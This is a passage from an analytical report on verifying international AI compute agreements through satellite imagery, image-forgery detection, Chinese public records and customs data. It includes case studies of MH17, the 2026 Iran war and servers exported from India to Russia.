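This reply addresses a more modest claim than the one Heim and Pilz doubted. Epoch AI's method has since made power estimates more useful, but analysts still have to identify the type of chip from sales records, company statements or an informed guess. Counting fans also doesn't show how heavily the cooling units are being used, so an analyst could not tell if a company had left half a hall empty for a year.

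Thermal images might show that a hall was running, though not what it was computing. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such images on working data centres.

Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI argues that the cooling equipment of very large data centres is hard to hide. It found Amazon and Microsoft sites in an Ohio business park, but it was already searching the park for a Meta site. As of 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent, and most of the entries are in the United States. A site's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that the site does not exist.

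The 2,000 servers in the tender notice would be hard to find in satellite images. Their 16,000 chips, at 1,000 watts each with the same overhead factor of 1.74, would need about 28 MW. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many below 100 MW. A 28 MW site could still exceed the compute cap, based on the earlier figures. The analyst would be unlikely to find the building by scanning the whole country, but could start with the city named in the tender.

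### What another analyst needs to repeat the work

Anyone repeating the work needs the same image, so the record should give the supplier, its catalogue number for the image, the date and time the satellite took it, the resolution, the camera angle and the site's coordinates. The Federation of American Scientists prints a date, coordinates and a supplier beneath its images of Colossus, but no catalogue number, so a reader who wanted to buy the same image would have to search for it. Analysts should draw outlines on a working copy, as with any other evidence. If the licence forbids sharing the image, the record should state where others can get it.

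Next, the analyst should outline and name each object, give the reason for the identification and list what else it might be. A note such as "Cooling tower, because of the large round fans, but possibly an air-cooled condenser" would let a second analyst find an error like the one at Fairwater and recalculate. The record should also include the dates on which the analyst looked and found nothing, since these set the limits of a bracket. For shadows, it should give the assumed height, the measured length and both possible dates.

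The file should record the inputs to the calculation, including the fan counts, the overheads, the assumed PUE and the source for the chip type. It should also record the version of the model, because Epoch AI has changed its own as it learned from errors. The estimate should have a range and a level of confidence. For permits and announcements, the file should note which facts come from the company.

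Publishing methods and data lets other researchers check individual entries without redoing everything. Epoch AI publishes its methods and lets anyone download its data as a spreadsheet. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) comes with a data set on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, with more than 20 variables for each project and over 1,000 quotations about them. A reader who doubts an entry on an operator's dealings with Chinese companies, for instance, may be able to read the quotation that supports it.

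## Faked satellite images, from flight MH17 to the 2026 Iran war

Counting fans or measuring shadows is no use if someone has altered the image or put a false date on it. Russia's defence ministry published misdated satellite images in 2014, and an Iranian newspaper published an altered one in 2026. Outsiders exposed both mainly by comparing them with other images of the same places.

### The Russian images of July 2014

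On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry presented six satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian forces with Buk anti-aircraft missiles near the flight path. Each image had a date and a time, but no time zone. The Hague District Court (2022) found that the missile was a Buk fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists.

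Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) compared four of the ministry's pictures with Google Earth images of the same places.

| Place | Ministry's date and claim | Bellingcat's date |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian base north of Donetsk | 14 July, launcher present | 31 May to 17 June |
| The same base | 17 July, launcher gone | 1 to 18 June |
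| Field near Zaroshchenske | 17 July, two launchers present | 14 July or earlier |
| The same field | 18 July, launchers gone | 15 July or earlier |

The evidence for the dates is stronger for the base than for the field. A vehicle at the base was leaking fluid, probably oil. Google Earth shows no puddle on 30 May and a large one on 19 June. The ministry's two pictures show smaller puddles, the second bigger than the first, so both were taken between those dates. For the field, Bellingcat relied on light and dark patches of soil, which can also change with moisture and lighting.

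The following month, Bellingcat used readers' donations to buy an image of the base from the American satellite company DigitalGlobe. The image was taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July, either 24 or 36 minutes apart from the ministry's picture, depending on which time zone the ministry's timestamp used. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) points out that the launcher was still in its yard.

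A working launcher might have driven off and returned in that time, so the slower changes are stronger evidence. The ministry's pictures showed worn grass that had recovered by July, vegetation that had since disappeared, and a field without the plough marks visible in the DigitalGlobe image. Google Earth images from 2 and 21 July matched the DigitalGlobe image, while one from 30 May largely matched the ministry's pictures.

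Bellingcat ruled out an honest mistake because the ministry had already insisted that its images were "absolutely accurate in terms of the location and time". The ministry's statement shows that officials stood by the dates when challenged, but it doesn't show that whoever prepared the slides knew the dates were wrong.

### The dispute over error level analysis

Bellingcat also argued that someone had added clouds to one picture and altered the area around the launchers in another. It used error level analysis, which looks for differences in compression within a picture. Saving a picture as a JPEG discards fine detail, and each further save at the same quality typically discards less than the one before. The analyst re-saves the picture and maps how much each part changes. A vehicle pasted in from another file may have been saved fewer times than the field around it, so it may change more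 and stand out on the map.

But even in an untouched picture, sharp edges and busy textures tend to change more than smooth areas. Neal Krawetz, who founded FotoForensics, the online tool Bellingcat had used, said the group had used it wrongly and ignored the pictures' poor quality. World BEYOND War's *Will NYT Retract Latest Anti-Russian ‘Fraud’?*, which is hostile to Bellingcat, quotes his criticism and adds that labelling a picture and saving it in different formats could explain the anomalies. Photoshop appeared in the metadata of the ministry's slides, but that proves little because staff needed some such program to add the labels.

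Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016), arms-control researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, reexamined the images with Tungstène, a professional forensic program. One of its filters maps the fine random noise in a picture. On that map, the launchers looked more like the added labels than like the surrounding field. Another filter, which looks for identical pixels, found suspicious repetition in the ground around the enlarged launchers. The researchers accepted that someone might have sharpened the launchers to make them clearer, but they could think of no motive for adding a cloud except to hide the terrain.

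According to Parry (2016), in *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report*, Krawetz called this report "outright fraud". Krawetz's objections weaken the claims about pasted clouds and launchers, but the evidence from the growing puddle and the plough marks doesn't depend on image compression or noise.

### Checking the satellite's position

Langbroek (2016), a satellite tracker who had given evidence to the Dutch parliament, thought the forensic critics should be taken seriously. He tested the picture of the field by working out which satellite could have taken it. The only high-resolution Russian satellite that fitted the time was Resurs-P1. At its highest point it was 57.5 degrees above the horizon, to the west, so a picture taken from it should have shown the launchers at an angle. A Buk launcher is about 3.8 metres high, so about two metres of its side should have been visible (3.8 × cos 57.5°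 ≈ 2.0), but the picture seemed to have been taken from directly overhead.

Two metres is only about two pixels at this satellite's resolution. Langbroek stressed that he was not a professional image interpreter and that processing might have changed the picture. He also found that the dates and times of the images Ukraine had published matched passes by three DigitalGlobe satellites. Russia had claimed that an American spy satellite took the images.

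The original files might have settled the argument, but the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* records that Russia supplied only low-resolution copies and said in March 2020 that it had not retained the imagery of the field. At the trial that June, prosecutors used a European Space Agency analysis to challenge the Russian pictures. The New Daily (2020) quoted one prosecutor as saying that Russia "did not act in good faith in this investigation".

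### The parked cars in Bahrain

In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, the state-aligned English-language newspaper Tehran Times posted two satellite images on X. It said they showed an American radar site in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike "completely destroyed" it.

DW's *Fact check* (2026) identified the site as a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "before" picture matched a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. According to Chopra's report for the news agency AFP, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026), a row of cars was parked in exactly the same places in the "after" picture. The same cars are very unlikely to have been in the same places a year later, after a strike, so whoever made the "after" picture almost certainly started from the old one and added the damage.

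The cars show that someone reused the image, but not what tool they used. The evidence that they used AI is that buildings changed shape between the two pictures and some of their lines no longer made sense. DW also reports that Iran had attacked this base and that authentic images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage, so exposing the fake did not disprove the attack. If somebody sent an AI verification body a faked picture of a data centre, the body would likewise have to reject the picture but still check the site.

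### Watermarks

AFP found a more direct sign of AI in another image from the war. The image supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran, while the real planes were elsewhere. The coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. AFP also detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add by slightly changing pixels across the picture. Google's detection software looks for that pattern.

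Finding a SynthID watermark is strong evidence that a Google tool made or edited the picture. It doesn't show how much the tool changed, and a person might have used the tool only to sharpen a real photograph. A government could also exploit the liar's dividend by running a genuine image of its own data centre through such a tool, then citing the watermark to discredit the image. The absence of a SynthID watermark means very little, since many other generators don't use SynthID and heavy editing may damage the watermark.

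### How detectors look for fakes

Many image generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps. This can leave a faint, regular pattern that becomes visible when software breaks the picture down into waves of different frequencies. The pattern varies between generators, so it can help identify which one made an image. Other detection methods examine texture or noise, because a generator doesn't reproduce a real sensor's noise exactly. But satellite companies sharpen and compress their images, which changes these same features in genuine pictures.

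A third group of detectors uses features learned by a large neural network. The network, trained on many ordinary pictures, converts an image into numbers that describe its content and texture. Researchers then train a much smaller program to use those numbers to tell real images from fake ones. Some detectors also analyze frequency or noise.

These methods work best when the whole image is synthetic. In a locally edited image, most of the pixels are genuine, so a single score for the whole image may miss the change. An editor can copy an object from another image, duplicate one within the same image, or have AI redraw a selected area (inpainting). Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset*, made 30 such fakes and matched the inserted objects to the scale of the scene in metres, so that their size would not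 give the edit away. A forger could make a similar edit to hide a new data centre, replacing its cooling units with bare ground.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

*Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, November 2025) compares two kinds of neural network trained on about 134,000 real and fake satellite images (elsewhere the study gives the total as 138,064). A vision transformer, which compares distant parts of an image, classified 95.11 per cent of the test images correctly. A convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring areas, was correct for 87.02 per cent. The test images came from the same two datasets as the training images, so the networks had already seen fakes from the same generators.

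A year later, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States published a harder test. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset, which contains 18,410 images. Eight generators made the wholly synthetic ones. The researchers trained five detectors on fakes from five of those generators and kept the other three for testing. They used three test sets: one with fakes from familiar generators, one with fakes from unfamiliar generators, and one in which the genuine images also came from unfamiliar sources.

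| Detector | Familiar generators | Unfamiliar generators | Unfamiliar generators and real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |

Four of the five detectors lost between 9 and 14 percentage points when the generators were new. The same four lost more in the last column, entirely because they flagged more genuine images as fake. Co-SPY recognised only 54 per cent of the genuine images from unfamiliar sources. Clouds, low contrast and landscapes without buildings or trees caused particular trouble, which is a concern for anyone checking a cleared site in a desert.

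The averages also hide large differences between generators. DINOv3-sup, the detector with the highest score in the last column, missed 232 of the 333 fakes made with RSPaint, a model designed to edit satellite images, but only 9 of the 333 made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose generator.

Older datasets can make detectors look better than they are. Arndt and colleagues trained the detector AIDE on one of the two datasets that Yerzhanuly used. It scored 100 per cent on that dataset's test images but only 48 per cent, about the same as guessing, on Arndt and colleagues' own dataset.

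They also tested programs that mark the altered parts of an image. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the altered area that a program finds with the share of its marked area that is really altered. A perfect score is 1. TruFor scored 0.62 as supplied and 0.795 after training on the new dataset. But the researchers used only one inpainting model and did not test these programs on unfamiliar kinds of editing, so a forger with a newer tool might evade detection more easily.

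### What an alarm is worth when fakes are rare

Suppose an AI verification body runs DINOv3-sup on every satellite image it receives, and the detector performs as it did in the hardest test. It would flag 72 per cent of fakes and 7 per cent of genuine images. How much an alarm means depends heavily on how common fakes are. For 10,000 images, the results would be:

| Share of images that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine images flagged | Chance that a flagged image is fake |
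|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3,600 | 350 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 72 | 693 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 699 | 1% |

If one image in 100 is fake, more than nine out of ten alarms are false, and the detector misses 28 of every 100 fakes. Even if it identified both real and fake images with 99 per cent accuracy, as it did with familiar generators, half of its alarms would be false. A body that accused a government whenever the detector raised an alarm would soon lose its credibility.

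A detector is more useful for an image that already looks suspicious. An alarm is about ten times as likely for a fake as for a genuine image (0.72 / 0.07), so it multiplies the odds that the image is fake by about ten. If an analyst starts with a 20 per cent probability that the image is fake (odds of one to four), an alarm would raise it to about 72 per cent (about ten to four), and no alarm would lower it to about 7 per cent.

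These calculations hold only if the forger has not seen the detector. A state could run its drafts through every public detector and publish only one that passed, which would make a clean result close to worthless. Using several detectors helps less than it seems to, because they may share weaknesses, and all five performed poorly on RSPaint.

The main fault in the Russian pictures of the base was their false date, which none of these detectors would have caught because misdating an old photograph doesn't require changing its pixels.

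### Tracing an image to its source

Alternatively, an analyst can establish an image's provenance by tracing it back to the satellite that took it. The simplest way is to order the original from the satellite's operator, using the catalogue number. An altered copy should differ from the operator's file, and the file's record should reveal a false date. The analyst has to contact the operator directly, because a logo on a picture is easy to copy. In early 2026, an account on X used the name and watermark of MizarVision, a Chinese satellite-imagery firm that doesn't post on X, to publish fake pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar.

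Satellite operators can also withhold images. During the Iran war, Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders. If a state supplies an image from its own satellite, anyone who wants the original must ask that state for it, and it may respond as Russia did in 2020.

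A second satellite avoids this problem if neither the accuser nor the accused controls it. Bellingcat's purchase of the DigitalGlobe image is the best example, and when fake pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger circulated in 2026, Vantor used its own imagery to help refute them. But often there is no second image. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service says that satellites record only 10 to 30 per cent of the time. Its investigators found no commercial image of the MH17 launch site from 17 July, and clouds spoiled the images from the next two days.

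Images of data centres are easier to check because the buildings don't move. If a state supplies an image of a large hall with rows of cooling towers, the AI verification body can wait for a clear day and buy its own image of the site. It may still be unable to check a brief event, such as lorries delivering equipment on a particular morning.

Radar satellites can help when clouds or darkness prevent ordinary photography. They send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, and metal equipment often reflects strongly. A forger of an ordinary image would also need a matching radar image. However, radar images take more skill to read, and a metal decoy can reflect as strongly as a working machine. If the state supplies the radar image too, both images still come from the same source.

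Signing an image makes later changes detectable. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets people attach a signed record to an image. The record contains hash values and can include who produced the image, when, with which device, and what edits followed. A satellite operator could sign each image when the data reaches the ground. Anyone can remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot, so a missing signature doesn't mean an image is fake.

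A valid signature doesn't make an image true. If Russia's ministry had signed its pictures in 2014, the signatures would have proved that they came from the ministry, which nobody disputed. The ministry could also have signed a false date. A timestamp added by an independent party on the day of capture in June would have exposed the deception, but a trusted timestamp from 17 July would not, because the pictures already existed by then.

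States may also have real reasons for withholding originals. The Russian ministry said it had blurred the field to hide its satellite's resolution. The United States gave the MH17 investigators no images, but gave them a written statement that it had detected a missile launch south of Snizhne. It let a Dutch prosecutor compare the statement with some of the secret sources, though not with all the underlying research and metadata. He reported that the sources supported the statement.

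An AI verification body could accept a similar arrangement, but other governments would have to trust its inspector's word. The body would usually do better to treat the state's image as a lead and buy its own image that it can show to everyone.

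## Chinese-language records that were removed or closed to foreigners

Analysts can often buy a second satellite image if they doubt the first, but planning approvals and tenders usually have a single original publisher, often a government office, which can remove them or block access from abroad. China's public records have revealed much about its AI data centres, but since 2022 Chinese authorities and companies have closed many such sources to foreigners, some only temporarily.

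### What the desert data centre records showed

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* analysed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings for about three dozen planned data centres in China's western deserts. Together the documents listed more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which could not legally be sold to China without an American licence, and the US government had issued none. A summary of the investigation, The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, reports that local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 of these projects in the last three months of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of the chips were meant for one compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang.

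Bloomberg confirmed that construction was under way on the outskirts of Yiwu. An employee of one of the area's largest investors said that DeepSeek and other AI start-ups had shown interest. Eight data centre operators ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. Invezz's *China's AI gamble* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 at least seven sites in Xinjiang had broken ground or signed contracts to provide AI computing. This evidence makes it unlikely that the projects existed only on paper, but construction doesn't show which chips the sites will use.

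The documents didn't explain how the companies would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had 115,000 of them or could obtain them. Two former senior American officials estimated that there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in the country, less than a third of what the Yiwu compound alone would need. American investigators and people in the Chinese black market knew of no smuggling network that could deliver 100,000 chips to one place. Some analysts thought the companies might mainly be showing support for Beijing's AI goals. The records are therefore good evidence of what the companies told officials they wanted, but not of what they would be able to run.

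### From plans to purchases

Other records are stronger evidence that someone has the chips. In December 2025, Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A firm owned by the government of Binhai county had invited bids for 48 servers with 384 H200 chips. The figures are consistent, at eight chips per server, but the notice was only a request. By contrast, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s, and researchers at several other institutions wrote that they had trained a model on four. The professor may have exaggerated to attract students, but both are claims to have owned or used the chips.

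Contracts are better evidence of a sale than tenders. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about 11.9 million yuan, or about 213,000 yuan each. The true number may be higher, because sellers often listed the chips in large orders that covered many products.

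ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a Reuters review in November 2026 covered more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, worth over 23 billion yuan in all. That total depends heavily on which documents an analyst counts, and it doesn't measure the hardware in use because it combines planned investments, signed contracts and completed installations. The same month, AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) described a purchase made in October, so reporters could evidently still find revealing procurement records after four years of closures.

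### What closed, and when

Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, began restricting foreign users in September 2022. *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (Zhu and Xie, 2023) cites sources who said these users had lost access to figures for home and land sales in some cities, as well as the names of companies' shareholders and ultimate controllers. Wind's sales staff attributed the change to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose rules on exporting data took effect that month. A foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the situation. The loss of ownership data matters for AI because such data can show who is behind an unfamiliar company named in a tender.

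CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended foreign access to theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data on 1 April 2023, but kept its largest journal collection open. California Digital Library's notice *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension* attributed the suspension to an audit of compliance with Chinese law on cross-border data. Most of this material came back about a year later. East View's *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), updated in April 2024, lists all four kinds as available again.

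The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was also motivated by alarm at American think-tank studies based on such sources. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* confirms that the newspaper named CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, because of its use of CNKI. The newspaper's list of restricted sources also included patents and procurement documents, according to investingLive's *Access to China economic & financial databases at Wind Information* (2023).

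Some information disappeared for Chinese readers too. In August 2023 the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate after it reached a record 21.3 per cent, and said it needed to improve its methods. It resumed in January 2024 with a new series that left out students. The old figures remained online, but nobody could add to that series.

Official websites have also become harder to reach from abroad. Brussee (2026) found in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* that the government of Anhui province had consistently blocked foreign visitors since October 2022, and that the Supreme People's Court had done so since September 2023. Jiangxi province blocked them in early 2025 and had unblocked its provincial sites by that November, but five of its cities were still blocking them. Li (2026) wrote in *China's Reverse Firewall* in June 2026 that people in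 many countries could not open the Central Party School's website when they looked for news of its reported new president.

Brussee also reports that after the UN human rights office used Chinese government websites in its 2022 report on Xinjiang, the authorities took down several of the sources and later reposted them without the sensitive passages. An analyst who checked only whether the pages still opened would have missed the changes.

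### Four causes that look alike from abroad

In November 2025 Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in Shanghai and 13 places outside mainland China. The share that loaded was 91.3 per cent from Shanghai, about 65 per cent from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and less than half from anywhere else. Only about 8 per cent of the sites showed clear signs of blocking foreign visitors. Most of the failures were time-outs, in which the request never got through.

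The time-outs were probably not deliberate. Brussee traced one request from the Netherlands that reached China quickly, then passed back and forth between routers in Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan until it expired. Time-outs were common in areas far from the main internet gateways, but not in Xinjiang or Tibet, where a censor would have had more reason to cause them. A site that times out may also block foreigners, so the share of sites that block them could be about 10 per cent.

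An analyst therefore has to rule out a slow connection, by retrying over several days, before testing for the four other causes.

| Cause | What the analyst may see | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Page not found", or a redirect to the home page | The page also fails from mainland China, an old capture shows that it existed, and similar pages nearby still open |
| Blocking of foreign addresses | "Forbidden", or a browser that cannot find the site at all | The same address opens from mainland China within the same hour |
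| Paywall or real-name login | A working site that asks for payment or a Chinese phone number | A visitor in mainland China without an account gets the same request |
| Link rot | "Page not found" | The document is at a new address, or unrelated pages of the same age have failed too |

Comparing access from different locations is a more reliable way to detect geoblocking than reading error messages. The court's site returned an unusually explicit error, which included the words "reason:GeoBL", according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Forbidden*. The city of Shaoyang's websites returned an error that normally indicates a server fault. Hong Kong is a poor substitute for the mainland in these tests, because about two-thirds of the sites that block other foreign visitors also block visitors from Hong Kong.

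Deletion and link rot are the hardest to tell apart because in both cases the page won't load from any location. The analyst can search the site for the notice's title and reference number, then check whether other notices from the same period are still online. Suppose a portal carried 12 notices that named Nvidia chips and 200 from the same months that did not. If 10 of the 12 are gone but only 10 of the 200, someone probably removed the Nvidia notices selectively. If 190 of the 200 are gone too, the portal has probably been redesigned. A careless analyst would mistake CNKI's yearbooks for deleted records, because they returned at a new address in March 2024 and the old links stayed dead.

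Login rules can also change whether a source counts as open. The company database Qichacha has asked foreign users for a Chinese phone number since April 2023, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity cards, so most foreigners can't get one, and the database no longer counts as open under the Berkeley Protocol. An investigator should consider the risk to a Chinese colleague before borrowing their account, and should record having used it. The same concern applies to asking a friend in Shanghai to test a link. Brussee instead used home internet connections provided by the proxy network company Bright Data.

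### China's security argument

Chinese officials have cited the risk of exposing secrets as a reason for tighter control. In 2018 an analysis on the website of the state secrecy agency warned that large-scale data collection blurs the line between secret and non-secret information, and gave Bellingcat as an example of an outside group capable of such collection. A 2022 State Council document told officials to prevent leaks caused by combining published government data. The concern is reasonable. A tender, a grid application and a satellite image may each be harmless, but outside analysts combine such records to find sites that governments want to keep secret, and can succeed.

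Blocking foreign IP addresses can also reduce the load from cyberattacks, which is why Russian government sites adopted it in 2022. The United States blocks visitors in mainland China and Hong Kong from some of its government and military websites.

Beijing may not have ordered every closure. Brussee found no public Chinese policy that mentions geo-blocking, and the practice varies by province. Inspectors can fail a local government's website for a leak or a security breach but don't test whether it opens abroad, so a cautious official has little reason to allow access from abroad. One Zhejiang site showed every visitor from outside mainland China and Hong Kong a notice that it had blocked their IP address over a "suspected attack", even if that address had never connected to the site before.

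CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that the restrictions make both countries less safe, because each knows less about the other and may miscalculate. CNAS has an interest in the matter, since it is one of the think tanks whose work reportedly provoked the restrictions. Still, an AI agreement would give both governments a reason to take this argument seriously. They could agree on a list of records that each would keep open to the other, such as tenders for large data centres.

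### What the surviving records leave out

The records that foreigners can still read are not a random sample. Anhui and its capital, Hefei, block foreign visitors from some of their websites. Reuters found a tender from a state-run AI institute in Hefei for a server with eight H200 chips, but an analyst in Europe who counted such tenders by province might find few in Anhui and conclude that little was happening there. The count would partly reflect how each province restricts access to its websites. If officials are also more likely to remove sensitive notices, the remaining ones will make AI projects look smaller and more civilian than they are. Announcements of projects that are never built have the opposite effect, making AI activity look larger than it is.

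A missing source is weak evidence of concealment. Suppose an analyst in Los Angeles thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a county is hiding a data centre, then finds that the county's website won't load. More than half of Chinese government websites don't load from Los Angeles. Even if a county with something to hide always took its site offline, the failure would be only about twice as likely for that county as for one with nothing to hide, so the probability would rise to about 33 per cent at most. If the site also fails to load from Shanghai, where few sites fail, that is stronger evidence, but a broken server could also explain it.

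### Recording the translation

Most people who judge a Chinese record will read it in translation, and a small change in wording can make a planned purchase look like a completed one. The Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper with an English edition, ran a headline that China "secures" 115,000 chips, but reported in the article below it that Bloomberg had found no evidence of this. The newspaper also changed Bloomberg's "some three dozen" data centres to "approximately 30". Korean commonly expresses "thirty-odd" with a suffix that is easy to translate as "approximately", though both errors may have come from editing.

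Chinese tenders are also easy to misread. 拟采购 means that a buyer intends to purchase something, while 已采购 means that it has done so. 招标 is an invitation to bid and 中标 is a winning bid. The number 11.5万 is 115,000, because 万 means ten thousand, and a translator who takes it for a thousand will be wrong by a factor of ten. A tender from the Xinjiang firm Urumqi Jiangsuan describes a hub of 20,000 petaflops, but how much computing that is depends on whether the figure refers to 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The "$3.9b" in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) is in Singapore dollars, and equals about 3 billion US dollars.

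The file should keep the original text beside the translation, with the capture's hash value. It should also record the translator's name, the date, and the name and version of any translation software. If a term has more than one plausible reading, the translator should list the alternatives and say which one the finding depends on. A second translator who has not seen the first translation should translate any passage that supports an accusation.

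Analysts should also record names in the original script. When CNKI's yearbook database returned in 2024, its Chinese name had changed from one meaning "China Statistical Yearbooks Database" to one meaning "China Economic and Social Big Data Research Platform". California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* reports that the English name stayed the same. An analyst who had recorded only the English name would not have noticed the change, and one who searched for the old Chinese name might have concluded that the database was gone.

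## Customs records and the servers shipped from India to Russia

A government office can delete its own tender notice, but goods that cross a border are normally declared in two countries, and outsiders may be able to see at least one of the declarations. Customs records could therefore help with "national technical means", the term *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses for methods that need little or no access from the state under suspicion.

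### 1,111 servers from a drug company

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia between April and August that year. The story ran in Bloomberg Law as *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024), and The Edge Malaysia (2024) reprinted it in full. The reporters used data from ImportGenius and NBD, two firms that compile trade records, and valued the shipments at $300 million. Two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S, imported the servers.

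| Field | What the records showed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Dell PowerEdge XE9680 | Dell sells this model with Nvidia or AMD chips |
| Specification | Nvidia H100 chips in 998 servers | The chips in the other 113 |
| Country of origin | Malaysia for at least 834 servers | The origin of up to 277 |
| Tariff code | 847150 | The code also covers ordinary computers |
| Price | $260,000 per server on average | 1,111 servers at that price cost $289 million, so one figure may be rounded |

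The XE9680 holds eight AI chips, so the 998 servers contained 7,984 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for the tender notice, that many chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, two and a half times the hypothetical cap. But no record shows that the chips ended up in one cluster, and two trading companies may well have resold them to many customers.

Shreya was an unlikely exporter of such machines. Its first recorded non-medical shipment in the period Bloomberg examined was $755,333 of computer hardware in September 2022. It sold $22 million of medicines to Russia between January 2022 and August 2024, while its server shipments over just five months were worth almost 14 times as much. An analyst could search for other exporters that suddenly start shipping goods unrelated to their usual business.

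Shreya didn't answer repeated requests for comment, and reporters found nobody available on two visits to its office. The company also ignored an invitation to respond from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which summarised the case in *Indian pharm co. exports Dell Technologies' servers to Russia despite intl. restrictions* (2024). Dell said it had stopped selling to Russia in February 2022 and acts against partners who break its rules. Nvidia and AMD said they work with partners to ensure compliance with export controls. In the statements that Bloomberg printed, nobody disputed the number of servers. The exports were legal in India, which has not joined the American and European sanctions.

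### What governments have done since

Three days after the story appeared, the United States imposed sanctions on Shreya. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) confirms that the company had sent AI servers to Russia, but values its shipments since 2023 at "tens of millions of dollars". Bloomberg's figure is at least three times as high. The Treasury may have counted only shipments it could confirm, or stopped counting earlier, but it published no breakdown. If it relied on the same commercial data as Bloomberg, its announcement supports the story less than it seems to.

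Sanctions decisions reflect policy as well as evidence. A senior official quoted by VOA said the action was meant to signal that Washington would act against Indian companies if talks made no progress. American companies may still trade with Shreya in medicines, according to Baker McKenzie's *Summary of October 30 OFAC, State and BIS Measures Against Russia*, so a later shipment between them would not necessarily break the sanctions. Shreya was still listed in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the Treasury's public register, at the end of December 2025. In July 2026 the United States removed four other Indian companies that it had sanctioned on the same day as Shreya. Nair (2026) names them in *US Removes Hyderabad, Ahmedabad and Delhi Firms From Russia Sanctions List*. The Treasury gave no reasons, according to The New Indian Express' *US de-lists four Indian companies sanctioned over Russia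 links* (2026), so the removal gives little indication of whether the original evidence was sound.

The trade records showed that a second Indian company, Hayers Infotech, had also sold technology to Main Chain, and Bloomberg found Hayers's nameplate at Shreya's offices. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), from the UK's financial sanctions office, gives Hayers's address as "Shreya House" and lists an email address on Shreya's domain. This supports Bloomberg's evidence of a link between the two companies, and is good evidence in itself, but the notice does not mention servers, quantities or values.

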